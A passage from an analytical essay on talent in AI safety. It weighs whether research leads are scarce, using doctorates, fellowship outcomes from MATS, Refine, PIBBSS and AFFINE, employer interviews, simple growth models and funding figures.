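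Doctorates also make many people unhappy. The former student blames hard problems, little structure, months without good news, and reviewers whose decisions seem random. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously bad. But he thinks much of the strain comes from trying to do something new with little feedback, and suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits may be no better off. If so, a miserable student who leaves to work alone may remain unhappy, while a structured job on a team could help. A reader who was determined not to become depressed considered this risk reason enough to look for another way to become a lead. Gleave suggests that people who are unsure try research at a university first, for example as a research assistant.

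The topic of the doctorate may also have nothing to do with safety. An ordinary machine learning department teaches students little about which results would matter, so Gleave advises them to learn this at safety conferences, in offices shared with safety researchers or through internships. The former student found that academics often react to an idea by asking whether it would make a popular paper. The student also regularly dropped ideas for lack of computing power, though interpretability and the design of tests for models need less of it.

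Even so, *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* supports the most important part of Gleave's argument. It says that one good reason to do a doctorate is the freedom to have ideas, watch them fail and get better at judging them, and that people wouldn't develop this taste if a boss told them what to work on.

### Is there time for five years of training?

Gleave expects the training to take about five years. He concedes that this looks unattractive to anyone who thinks transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) will probably arrive sooner. A student who took his advice in autumn 2024, the year his essay appeared, would finish in about 2029, and one who starts in autumn 2027 would finish in about 2032.

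Gleave argued that with ten years to go, a new lead would still have five years to contribute. A reader answered that people confuse "in about ten years" with "probably within ten years", and that if it might happen next year, people should start doing research immediately. Someone else replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future. A doctorate that made a person's research three times as good could be worthwhile even if it left them only half as long to do research.

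A simple model shows how much the value of a doctorate depends on the assumptions. Suppose one person starts useful research now, while another spends five years on a doctorate, contributing nothing until it ends, and then does research that is either 1.5 or 3 times as good. Both stop when transformative AI arrives. One version of the model uses a known arrival date, and the other assumes the same chance of arrival every year. The table shows the second person's expected contribution divided by the first's, so figures above 1 favour the doctorate.

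| When transformative AI arrives | Research 3 times as good | Research 1.5 times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly in 10 years | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Even chance within 10 years | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Even chance within 5 years | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Even chance within 3 years | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can strengthen the case for doing a doctorate before starting research. A doctorate looks better if there is an even chance of arrival within ten years than if arrival in ten years is certain, because transformative AI might also take 20 or 30 years, which would leave time for a long career of better research. This could change if research in the early years counts for more, as it might if few other people would be ready in time.

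The gain in quality matters as much as the date, and nobody has measured it. A reader suggested the figure of three only as an illustration. The model also understates what both people contribute, because a doctoral student who works on safety can contribute long before graduating, and a person who starts now will improve with practice. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a student can leave if timelines start to look short or a better opportunity comes up, though she may upset her advisor. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* was written by a former student who had planned from the start to reconsider, left when the time came, and thinks many more students should do the same.

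### Leads who have no doctorate

Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide said that ten people without doctorates were clearly worth funding as leads. It also said that several of them might do much better work in five years if they took a doctorate instead of carrying on, so the passage is weaker evidence against Gleave than it first seems. Because that part of the guide came almost entirely from Shah, the guide and Shah count as one opinion.

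Nobody seems to have repeated the count, so more recent evidence comes from individual careers. Nanda and Olah, who lead the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have no graduate degrees. Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, has a master's degree in physics. Among the founders of the agendas described earlier, Christiano, Evans and Murfet had doctorates, while Olah, Hoogland, Yudkowsky and Soares did not.

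Nanda, Olah and Hoogland, the best-known leads without doctorates, all work on some form of interpretability. Gleave had made a partial exception for mechanistic interpretability, where he thought working without a mentor might be only a modest handicap because experiments produce results quickly. We can therefore learn little from these three about fields where results take a year or never come.

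Some contributors do get to practise choosing research directions. In the discussion of Gleave's essay, an engineer without any degree described publishing papers with little mentoring, joining OpenAI, and then spending substantial time on self-chosen research directions, with advice from a manager and many colleagues. The engineer called this career quite unusual. Another participant guessed that five years as a research engineer teach research skills about as well as most doctorates, or slightly better, but had the impression that DeepMind was a particularly bad place to learn them this way. An aspiring lead who takes such a job should find out whether engineers on that team ever run projects they have proposed. Rogers-Smith thought an engineer could gradually become a lead but would have less time for research than a doctoral student.

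Individual careers can't show which route works best, because nobody knows how many people tried each one. Suppose 20 of 200 people with doctorates became research leads, a success rate of 10%, and ten people without doctorates also became leads. If 1,000 people had tried without a doctorate, their success rate would be only 1%. If only 50 had tried, it would be 20%, and skipping the doctorate would look like the better choice.

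### What MATS figures can show

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor for 12 weeks. After the summer 2025 programme, 75 of the 98 fellows went on to a six-month extension. At one meeting a week, a fellow who stayed for both parts would meet a mentor about 38 times, compared with about 250 meetings between a doctoral student and her supervisor over five years.

The leaders of MATS don't think that three months can turn a beginner into a researcher. Ryan Kidd, its co-director, says that training a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that much of the knowledge passes only from mentors, who are scarce, to their apprentices. So MATS mostly tries to help people who are already heading into the field progress faster.

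Many fellows then take one of the other routes. In December 2024, MATS reported that of the 36 people who had taken part in its spring extension that year, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, 6% were at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found a job. So people choosing between a fellowship and a doctorate are often only choosing which to do first.

In a 2025 advertisement for its ninth programme, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had graduated before that year were working on AI safety or security, and that 10% had co-founded still-active organisations in the field. These figures are impressive for a short programme, but they don't show how many alumni became research leads.

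The 80% includes anyone with a job in the field, so an engineer who runs experiments counts the same as the colleague who designed them. Kidd wrote in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders* that MATS places researchers mainly as Iterators, so most alumni are probably closer to the engineer. Some of those Iterators will have since become leads, but the figure doesn't show how many.

The 10% figure leaves out leads who joined an existing organisation and includes founders who don't lead research. Timaeus, for example, is on MATS's list of organisations that alumni co-founded. Its core team when it was announced in 2023 was Hoogland, a former MATS fellow who became executive director, van Wingerden, who handled operations and finances, and Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach. According to the announcement, the research agenda came from Murfet, who was not on that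 team, so a count of founders would leave out Murfet but include van Wingerden.

Alumni surveys come a little closer to showing which training produces research leads. Several alumni told MATS in 2024 that they had started organisations to pursue a specific research agenda, and one said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, would not exist without the programme. But only 46% of the people from the first four programmes answered that survey. The forum post *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the 72 respondents were working on alignment. The share among all alumni of those programmes could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the non-respondents were doing.

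In a later survey, in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked 123 respondents about their employers, papers and grants, but not whether they chose their own research questions. When respondents explained how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Much of the benefit therefore seems to be help in getting the next position, where a future lead may learn the rest of what the role requires.

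People disagree about whether MATS has become better at finding potential leads. Its acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and Kidd says that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings and a programming test, rose consistently. A critic in the same discussion thought the typical fellow had become worse, and claimed that half of a recent cohort could hardly explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth programmes thought this was too strong, and said most fellows in the eighth were very concerned about the risk. But they remembered the fourth as having a few extremely impressive people, and more very incompetent ones.

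That last observation could matter a great deal for leads, even though it comes from one person's memory. Selecting on technical scores can raise the average while rejecting some odd applicants, including the few who might have started a research agenda. MATS could test this by comparing what the early and late cohorts are doing ten years after they finish.

Employers have trouble recognising leads too. In interviews in late 2025, MATS heard that three-month projects are often too short to distinguish truly independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. A fellow might produce an excellent paper because her mentor picked the question, noticed a problem in week five and suggested the experiment that solved it. Another fellow might have done all of that herself, and the two papers would look the same to an employer. Some interviewees wanted mentors to fill in a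 standard evaluation covering independence and research taste. This would help, though a mentor who has made most of the decisions hasn't seen how the fellow decides alone.

### Refine

Adam Shimi meant his incubator, Refine, to produce independent researchers with agendas radically different from the existing ones, as Christiano's and Wentworth's had been. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker, funded Refine's only group, which ran from August to October 2022.

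Shimi chose five people: Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. He looked first for resourcefulness, then unusual ideas, then an understanding of alignment. Two had been deeply involved in the field, two had thought a lot about the problem on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

According to the plan Conjecture published in July, participants would spend two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on different views of the alignment problem. For the next ten weeks, each participant would repeat the same cycle. She would propose an idea, then discuss with Shimi its assumptions, most interesting part and failings. If the discussion raised questions worth pursuing, she would work on those; otherwise she would write up what she had learned and start on something new. Shimi gave feedback on everybody's ideas himself, as the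 kind of generalist mentor he had argued for.

This was intensive practice at generating and filtering ideas. It gave much less practice at responding to results, because a few weeks of discussion alone would have produced hardly any.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, published in November, Shimi wrote that Refine had achieved its original aim with none of its five participants. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Another was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

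He was pleased with much of the rest. The participants had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told him that the group had come to understand the problem deeply. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

Shimi blamed the failure on three mistakes. He had advertised on websites and chat groups where people already talked about AI risk, which were unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He had chosen people who each lacked at least one trait that an independent researcher needs, such as the ability to tolerate insecure work or to change one's mind. And he had given them too little structure. He thought he should have begun with a brief overview of existing research and exercises in finding flaws in it, because much of his feedback went into making ideas relevant to alignment.

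Shimi also came to doubt Refine's aim, because a programme that trains people to find new directions leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. He had a plan for working on that question himself, so he decided not to run Refine again.

Other alignment researchers thought his measure was too harsh. One argued that even a perfectly run programme would very rarely produce a new direction, and that variations on existing approaches should be the most common kind of success. Another suggested judging programmes by whether established researchers thought the participants were well on the way to something new.

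Shimi applied this measure early, within weeks of a three-month programme, whereas Christiano's agenda took him at least four years. The group was also very small. If each of the five participants had a 20% chance of founding a new agenda, which would be a remarkably high success rate, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none of them did. Still, the result rules out the hope that three months of good discussion will usually be enough.

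Some participants stayed in the field in other roles. Gietelink Oldenziel helped start Timaeus a year later and has since announced a conference for alignment researchers. Linsefors mentored at the AFFINE seminar in 2026.

### PIBBSS and AFFINE

Refine took people who were interested in alignment and hoped they would become original. The PIBBSS fellowship (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) took researchers who already knew another field and introduced them to alignment. Its first programme, in the summer of 2022, had 20 fellows from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, philosophy and economics. They spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk and then 12 weeks on research projects, with 14 alignment researchers as mentors.

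The organisers judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research programmes. One fellow studied how well people could resist manipulation by future AI systems. This success rate is much higher than Shimi's zero out of five, but PIBBSS set a much lower bar, and the organisers were assessing their own programme. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise.

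The PIBBSS organisers were most disappointed that their fellows published little. Many fellows were still pursuing academic careers and aimed for finished papers instead of quick posts that others could criticise. Those with little research experience struggled most, and the organisers became less willing to accept anyone who hadn't done research at graduate level. Two years later, PIBBSS again found that more senior fellows produced more complete work. The fellowship therefore works best as an addition to a doctorate, and may suit people who have learned research methods but not what matters for safety. A reader of Gleave's essay similarly suggested that the field should recruit more people who already have doctorates.

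PIBBSS has also moved towards longer support. In January 2024 it began to take on affiliates, and it later estimated that funding an affiliate for six months would cost about $50,000, compared with $30,000 for a fellow for three months. It still runs the fellowships, and in 2026 it invited applications for its first winter programme, due to start in Cape Town that November.

The organisers of AFFINE went further than Shimi in removing pressure. For a month in 2026, 30 participants, most with a background in science or mathematics, discussed the foundations of alignment without having to produce anything. The organisers believe that short programmes push newcomers into existing approaches, because the only way to show results within months in an unsettled field is to borrow someone else's view of the problem. At first the participants didn't believe they were free from judgement, and tried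 to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them to look in the right sort of direction and not to attempt anything they could finish in a month.

AFFINE had mentors who gave talks and advice, but it didn't assign each participant to one. The organisers think that good mentors are too scarce for this and that following a mentor discourages people from taking the initiative. Participants learned mostly from each other, using an app to offer to explain subjects. Gleave would probably object that thirty people can teach each other decision theory very well but may all admire the same bad idea if none of them has spent years on a failed agenda.

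A month later, participants rated AFFINE 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. Refine's participants had been just as enthusiastic, so high ratings are weak evidence that a programme will produce leads. The organisers admit that they can't measure whether people thought freely without worrying about output, which was their main aim. They have planned another seminar and a fellowship to support longer periods of thought.

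## How strong is the evidence that research leads are scarce?

Leads are the field's bottleneck if one more of them would do more for AI safety than one more person in any other role, such as engineer, research manager or head of operations. Difficulty hiring leads isn't enough to show this, because good people are hard to find for most jobs. Gleave called the role only one of the key bottlenecks, so he could still be right if an extra person in one or two other roles would do more.

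Whether research leads are scarce depends on how many people the field already has in other roles. Suppose an organisation has three leads, each able to supervise five junior researchers. If it has 12 juniors, it can take on three more without another lead. Once it has 15, a sixteenth would get little guidance, while a fourth lead would make room for five more. But the fourth lead would add much less if the organisation couldn't pay five more salaries.

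An organisation that hires a research lead from another safety group fills its own gap but leaves that group short of one. The field gains a lead only if somebody trains a new one or persuades one to move from another subject.

The best evidence would come from employers' choices. Researchers could ask employers whether they would rather have one more lead or two more contributors, or record how long each kind of post stays empty and how much employers pay to fill it. Nobody seems to have published such figures for AI safety, so the evidence that leads are scarce is mostly what employers say in interviews.

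### What employers report

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mainly about technical work. MATS reported that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, so an organisation may be unable to grow even when it has the money.

Organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who need hardly any supervision, typically experienced researchers who can set an agenda and be useful immediately. A bad hire would use up time that senior staff don't have, so employers trust a recommendation from a respected colleague who has worked with the candidate more than interviews or publications. This selectiveness probably prolongs the shortage, because employers who have no time to train juniors hire seniors instead, and fewer juniors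 then get the experience that would make them senior.

80,000 Hours also blames a shortage of managers for the difficulty of getting a job in technical safety. Ryan Kidd of MATS said in a January 2026 interview (Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that people at OpenAI were managing 10 to 20 others each, and that one person in Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. He said that team was tripling in size every year and FAR.AI was doubling. Kidd said fast-growing teams needed recruits who could quickly become research leads and managers, and he called this the limiting constraint. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need, but that candidates weren't good enough.

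Rapid growth makes it hard to find enough managers. If a team of 20 people with two managers triples to 60 within a year, it needs four more managers to keep the same ratio, and most of the people it can choose from have only just arrived.

MATS called its report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report, which doesn't give the number of interviewees who complained about supervision. The interviewees know better than anyone how stretched they are, but people who run teams may find it easier to blame slow growth on weak applicants than on their own management. Some larger organisations had enough senior staff to take on more people but couldn't get the posts approved, so another lead would not have helped them.

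The other sources add less support than their number suggests. Kidd gave Teichman strategic direction and helped edit the report, so the podcast isn't independent of it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, also concluded that senior researchers were scarce, but it relied largely on Teichman for this. It also cited research by the training organisation BlueDot. Its author, who had been in the field for only four months, warned that most of the review drew heavily on Kidd and MATS. 80,000 Hours thanked Gleave for reviewing its article, so the article isn't an independent check on his opinion.

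### Far more fellows than posts

The 2026 review has better evidence about junior researchers. It projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete technical research fellowships in 2026, even though many programmes accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. Programmes were still expanding. For example, MATS (2026) added an autumn fellowship as it moved to three fellowships a year.

By comparison, about 70 technical safety organisations counted in September 2025 had roughly 620 full-time staff, and that number had been rising by about 21% a year. Another year of growth at that rate would add 130 people, or one for every 17 fellows. The true ratio must be less extreme, because some people attend several fellowships, others go back to a degree, and the count misses many researchers in universities and in China. But these errors would have to be enormous for junior researchers to look scarce.

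So one more ordinary fellow probably adds less than one more person who can supervise fellows. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that additional training programmes would still be valuable if they aimed at more senior people or at jobs that remain hard to fill. The surplus of fellows doesn't prove that supervision limits the number of jobs, though, because a shortage of money or approved posts would produce the same surplus.

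The review also reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which counts against a shortage of supervisors. If a programme has thousands of applicants and still leaves places empty, its mentors' time can't be the only limit. Either too few applicants are good enough, or the programme fails to recognise those who are. The review's author suspects that many promising people are rejected more or less at random because staff have very little time to read each application.

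### How many leads there are

Nobody seems to have tried to count research leads directly since 2022, when Shah and Rogers-Smith listed ten who had no doctorate. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) allows a rough estimate. It sorts the year's work into about 70 agendas and names some of the people behind each. Its compilers also collected all the papers of about 120 safety researchers, according to its *Methodology* page.

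The number of agendas is a poor guide to the number of leads. Arb Research's review used "agenda" loosely, for work with similar methods, similar aims or a recognisable group of people around a leader. Olah's work on circuits at Anthropic is a very coherent agenda, but the review also includes "iterative alignment", the ordinary training of models to give better answers. Arb Research guessed that more than 500 people do this work, mostly at large companies, and described it as leaderless.

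Many other agendas have several leads. For research on lie detectors, Arb Research lists 17 people, including Gleave and Nanda. Some of the 17 presumably chose the questions while others built the detectors, but the list doesn't distinguish between them. The lists also overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. Vincent Conitzer, who applies game theory to AI, appears under three agendas.

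The company entries are a little more informative. Arb Research lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic and names the heads of 12, with a question mark beside one. Each head probably qualifies as a lead, and a large team such as Olah's may well include several more.

The number of leads can also be estimated from the 620 staff, who would include about 103 leads if each lead supervised five people. This is close to the 120 researchers whose papers Arb Research followed and not far above the number of agendas, so 100 seems a reasonable guess for the organisations in the count. But nobody knows how many people a typical lead supervises. The estimate would fall to 56 if each supervised ten people and rise to 207 if each supervised two.

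Counting leads at universities could raise the total considerably. An automated survey of two large machine learning conferences in 2026 classed 999 of the accepted papers as AI safety research. Of the 954 whose full text it could retrieve, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. If each of the other 804 papers had a lead, and each lead was responsible for three of them, there would be 268 more leads.

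Whether these academics count as potential leads depends on what the field needs from a lead. They generate ideas, respond to results and supervise students, and they usually have more experience doing so than leads at small nonprofits. But many of them may never have asked whether their results would reduce the worst risks from AI. Someone who thinks they could learn to judge this would count several hundred potential leads, while someone who doubts it would count about 100.

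### Can the number of leads keep up?

A simple example, with entirely invented assumptions, shows how a shortage could develop. The field starts with 100 leads, each supervising five juniors, for a total of 600 people. After five years, one junior in ten becomes a lead. Nobody leaves, and no leads arrive from outside.

In five years, the 500 juniors produce 50 new leads, so the number of leads grows from 100 to 150, or about 8% a year. Those 150 leads can supervise 750 juniors, so the field has room for 900 people. But Arb Research's *Methodology* page puts the growth of the field at around 20% a year. At that rate, the field would have almost 1,500 people after five years. Either about 600 of them would have no supervisor, or each lead would have to supervise nine juniors instead of five, rising to 15 or 16 after ten years.

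Different assumptions give different growth rates:

| Assumptions | Yearly growth in leads |
|---|---|
| Original example | 8% |
| Ten juniors per lead | 15% |
| One junior in five becomes a lead | 15% |
| Training takes two and a half years | 18% |
| A quarter of existing leads leave every five years | Just under 5% |

Halving the training time helps more than doubling either of the other two numbers, because new leads start training their own juniors sooner. None of these changes alone is enough to reach 20%. Three in ten juniors would have to become leads to reach it with five juniors per lead and five years of training.

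These numbers may also depend on each other. A lead with ten juniors has less time for each, and if only one in 20 then becomes a lead, the growth rate falls back to 8%. The field would have twice as many supervised juniors but no more leads. This is a worry at companies where one person manages 18 others, although those managers may share the supervision with experienced people on their teams.

If there were 100 leads in 2025 and their number had grown at the rate in the original example, there would have been about 30 in 2010. That is surely too many, because only three of the organisations in the count of 620 staff existed then: MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and DeepMind, which had just been founded. If there were actually ten leads in 2010, their number grew by about 17% a year, and if there were five, by about 22%. Leads therefore probably multiplied roughly as fast as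 the rest of the field.

They could do so because many leads didn't spend five years as a junior in AI safety. Some, like Olah, started leading research early, and others, like Murfet, arrived with years of experience in another subject. In the example's first year, the field needs 20 new leads to grow by 20%. Eight would come from its own juniors, so it would have to recruit 12 from elsewhere, a small number compared with the hundreds of academics who already publish on safety.

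The assumption that no leads arrive from outside therefore matters more than any number in the table. If a dozen experienced researchers a year can learn what matters for safety and want to work on it, the number of leads can keep up with the field's growth for now. If they can't or won't, the field will have to rely on slow training, and the shortage will get worse. The field's early history suggests that outsiders can make the move, but in 2010 a few newcomers were enough to double the number of leads. After five more years of 20% annual growth, the field would need about 30 leads a year from outside, up from about 12.

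### Supervisors and people with new agendas

Most of this evidence is about a shortage of people who can supervise. Gleave made a stronger claim about people who can develop a compelling new agenda, but employers don't seem to be looking for many of them. MATS found that technical organisations most wanted Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an established agenda. Cognitive Revolution quotes Kidd as saying that nobody is hiring Connectors, partly because the good ones are already well known and often run their own organisations.

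This doesn't settle whether the field needs more agendas. An organisation that grew up around singular learning theory has little use for a newcomer with a rival theory, however promising. MATS suggested that training people to set agendas might be worth more to the field than training people to work on existing ones. Most of the technical organisations it interviewed also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the experimental work. But these are opinions about the future, and it isn't clear that employers predict it well.

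The field may also not need more agendas of ordinary quality. With 620 people and about 70 agendas, the average agenda has around nine people. Some have far fewer. Arb Research names only three people for Vanessa Kosoy's programme, which seeks a mathematical theory of intelligent agents and of what it means for two of them to be aligned. A new agenda would take some of its first researchers from existing ones, so to help the field it would have to be better than the work they left or attract people who would not otherwise have worked on safety.

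So people who can start a reasonable new agenda may not be scarce in any way that matters, but someone whose agenda would be better than most of the existing 70 could be extremely valuable, even if no organisation had advertised for such a person. Nobody can reliably tell the two apart at the start, so a count of agenda-setters would not show how many of the more valuable kind the field lacks.

Supervisors don't need this kind of originality. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find, and argues that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. Kidd agrees that managers are in demand, especially at organisations with 10 to 30 staff. In 2024, yams and colleagues had already found that organisations of this size preferred Amplifiers. But Kidd thinks these organisations struggle to find managers because they want people who are good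 at managing and also have research experience, which is a rare combination.

An organisation can sometimes split the job. Kidd says that Google partly separates managing research from managing people, and that MATS tries to do the same with its mentors and research managers. How much this helps depends on how much of their time supervisors spend on decisions that need research judgement.

Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week for supervision and each junior needs four, so she can supervise five. If only an hour and a half of those four hours needs her judgement, a research manager could take over the rest. The lead could then guide 13 juniors, and the manager would spend about 33 hours a week on them. The team could take on eight more juniors by hiring the manager, compared with five more by hiring a second lead.

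Suppose instead that three of the four hours need the lead's judgement. With a manager's help she could guide only six juniors, or perhaps seven if she worked an extra hour. The manager would therefore add room for one or two juniors, while a second lead would again add room for five. The organisation is short of managers in the first case and short of leads in the second, but from outside both would look like the shortage of supervisors that MATS described.

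Work on the lie detector includes both kinds of task. A manager could find help for a contributor who was stuck on a bug, but might not know how to interpret the detector's false alarms on fiction. Junior researchers probably need more of a lead's judgement when the question is new, and more practical help when they are running well-defined experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how leads divide their time between these two kinds of help.

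### Rival shortages

Other people in the field think the worst shortage is outside research. In *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists*, Topaz, agucova (a forum name) and Bates (2026) argued that one of the largest gaps was in competent generalists, such as programme managers, chiefs of staff, people who run operations, heads of organisations and founders. They thought many capable young people could learn these jobs but applied for research fellowships because those offered a visible route into the field.

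The 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* supports part of this argument. It lists operations jobs among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones such as head of operations. An organisation without someone to handle hiring, contracts and budgets may be unable to add researchers even if it has enough leads. A good head of operations might therefore allow it to add several researchers, much as a lead does. The two can also be worth more together, since a new lead is of limited use if the organisation takes nine months to hire her team.

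Employers describe hiring for non-research jobs in nearly the same words they use for research. Hundreds of people apply, and almost none meet the organisation's expectations. For senior operations posts, employers complain that they can find young people who care about the mission or experienced people who don't, but few who are both experienced and motivated. If every senior job in the field is hard to fill, the difficulty of finding good research leads is weaker evidence that they are the most important shortage.

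Employers may struggle to find research leads partly because of where they look. According to the review, there were almost no pools of experienced people outside AI safety from which to recruit fieldbuilders, the people who run training programmes and bring others into the field. When a reader questioned this, the author explained that such people existed but didn't share an obvious community through which employers could reach them. Another reader still disagreed, because environmental, labour and religious movements have decades of experience in this work, and suggested that the field might be looking in the wrong places. Employers who rely on recommendations from trusted colleagues may similarly overlook potential research leads, such as professors whom none of those colleagues know.

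The review also reports other possible shortages. Nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for information security skills, and few programmes train people for that work in AI safety. In a 2024 survey, leaders in effective altruism, a movement that has provided much of the field's funding, expected leadership and strategy to be the most valuable skills to recruit for. But the survey covered the whole movement, which also works on global poverty and animal welfare, so its results may not apply to AI safety.

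Only about 30 to 60 grantmakers, the people who decide which projects a foundation will fund, worked on AI safety worldwide in 2026. Together they gave out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Even if 60 of them gave out only $200 million, each would be responsible for more than $3 million a year. Some have said they pass over promising projects because they have no time to examine them. One more grantmaker could therefore make several research projects possible, if there were people able to lead them.

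Most of the organisations that describe a shortage are also trying to fill it. MATS trains researchers, and the post about generalists announced a residency for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering the field. They may have chosen this work because they noticed a real need, but their accounts can't show which need is greatest. Each organisation also sees a different part of the field. For example, research managers see juniors waiting for guidance, and foundation staff see applications that nobody has had time to read.

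The review contains one direct comparison between two scarce groups, senior AI safety workers and grantmakers. Its author asked an AI governance grantmaker why so many grantmakers had little professional experience. The grantmaker replied that when an effective senior person leaves AI safety work to make grants, the loss is usually huge and may be greater than the benefit. If that is right and also holds for technical research, a good research lead is worth more than an additional grantmaker. But the grantmaker had started making grants young, and so had a personal reason to think foundations can manage without senior people.

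## Are there enough posts and funds for research leads?

Very few organisations advertise for people who can develop a compelling new agenda, though they should be competing to hire such people if they are scarce. FAR.AI's advertisement for a research lead was an exception. Most employers want people to work on questions that somebody else has already chosen. Perhaps the field needs fewer new agendas than Gleave thinks, or perhaps the people who could develop them have nowhere to work.

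### What employers wanted in 2024

MATS began its 2024 interviews because people kept saying that AI safety's greatest shortage was research leadership. After 31 interviews, each lasting 30 minutes to two hours, yams and colleagues concluded that this was only partly right. It was true mainly of mid-sized organisations that needed more leaders, and even these often valued skill with people more than research insight.

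Safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted experienced Iterators, MATS's term for researchers who experiment quickly. These teams had a long backlog of experiments, and of questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Nonprofits with fewer than ten staff also wanted Iterators. Most had formed around one founder's ideas and needed people to test them, so they had little use for a second Connector, the type who originates ideas.

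Nonprofits with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers, because they needed people to manage projects and staff. Several of these employers had noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be bad at compromise. The employers preferred people who were easier to work with, since their existing leaders could supply the vision. Universities mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the companies and small nonprofits did.

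Anyone who clears the companies' backlog without help has to turn vague questions into experiments and decide what to try next. The companies were therefore asking for people who could do part of a research lead's job, but not for people with their own research agendas.

A member of the MATS team later described a typical request as 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. If technical safety organisations, which have roughly 620 people, doubled in size by hiring in those proportions, they would add 10 to 20 Connectors. Employers would struggle to fill even that small number of posts if only five suitable people existed.

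Most organisations would make an exception for an experienced researcher with a strong record of influential ideas. This would help Christiano today, but would have done little for him in 2014, when he had only begun to blog about alignment. Even a famous Connector might not suit an organisation whose leaders disagreed with the Connector's ideas.

Someone whom employers turn away can apply for a grant and work alone. But funders of independent researchers told MATS that they already had plenty of talented applicants. They wanted more proposals in a few established directions and fewer speculative new agendas, so the applicant would face the same preference as with employers.

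One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking companies how many chief executives they want. Each company wants only one, even if the economy badly needs more founders. A MATS team member replied that the report covered the needs of new organisations only briefly, and that this was deliberate. The interviews are therefore good evidence that existing organisations had few openings for originators, but not that the field had enough of them.

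### A research lead who wanted to leave

A reader who was already a research lead made the most direct challenge to Gleave and colleagues. He agreed that the field needed more leads but found it hard to encourage anyone to become one, because the careers open to them afterwards were so unattractive.

Large funders' calls for proposals covered narrow areas, and he thought following a grantmaker's research direction rather defeated the purpose of being a lead. There might be no organisation working on something similar. A university would expect him to move, teach a lot and live on much less than a research contributor earns. Small funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund could take more than three months to decide, and then paid for only a year at a time. Open Philanthropy hired very few researchers with the freedom to choose their own work. He admitted a big part of him wanted to leave AI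 safety for a while.

He made three proposals:

- Open Philanthropy should invite applications from researchers it might want to support as individuals, even if their research didn't excite it.
- The Long-Term Future Fund should decide faster, answer emails and give grants for several years.
- Somebody should found an organisation like a university department, which would hire leads to pursue their own interests, provide offices and visas, and help them apply for money to pay their teams.

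Gleave accepted much of this. He said there was huge demand for research leads in general, but that the people who hire and fund them often have narrow interests. They give plenty of support to agendas whose value is obvious to them, but a novel agenda takes time to understand, and they won't spend that time without a strong sign that it is worth it. He wanted someone to set up an organisation with broader tastes than FAR.AI's, and offered advice to anyone who tried.

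Others saw practical difficulties. One participant pointed out that Open Philanthropy had already tried a fellowship for promising individuals and dropped it. He also doubted that an organisation could be neutral between agendas and still choose well, because researchers judge ideas best in their own area. He suggested that a funder pick several department heads with different agendas and let each choose leads in their own field. This arrangement would allow more variety than most employers do, but a lead whose agenda resembled none of the heads' would still not get a post.

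### What has changed since 2024

There is far more money. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which relies partly on guesses from public information, lists funders that gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expected to give almost $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals include policy and other work, and count some money twice. More than half of the 2026 total was expected from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so one foundation's opinion of an agenda matters greatly. Further growth is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the next wave of donations depends on the AI companies' stock-market listings.

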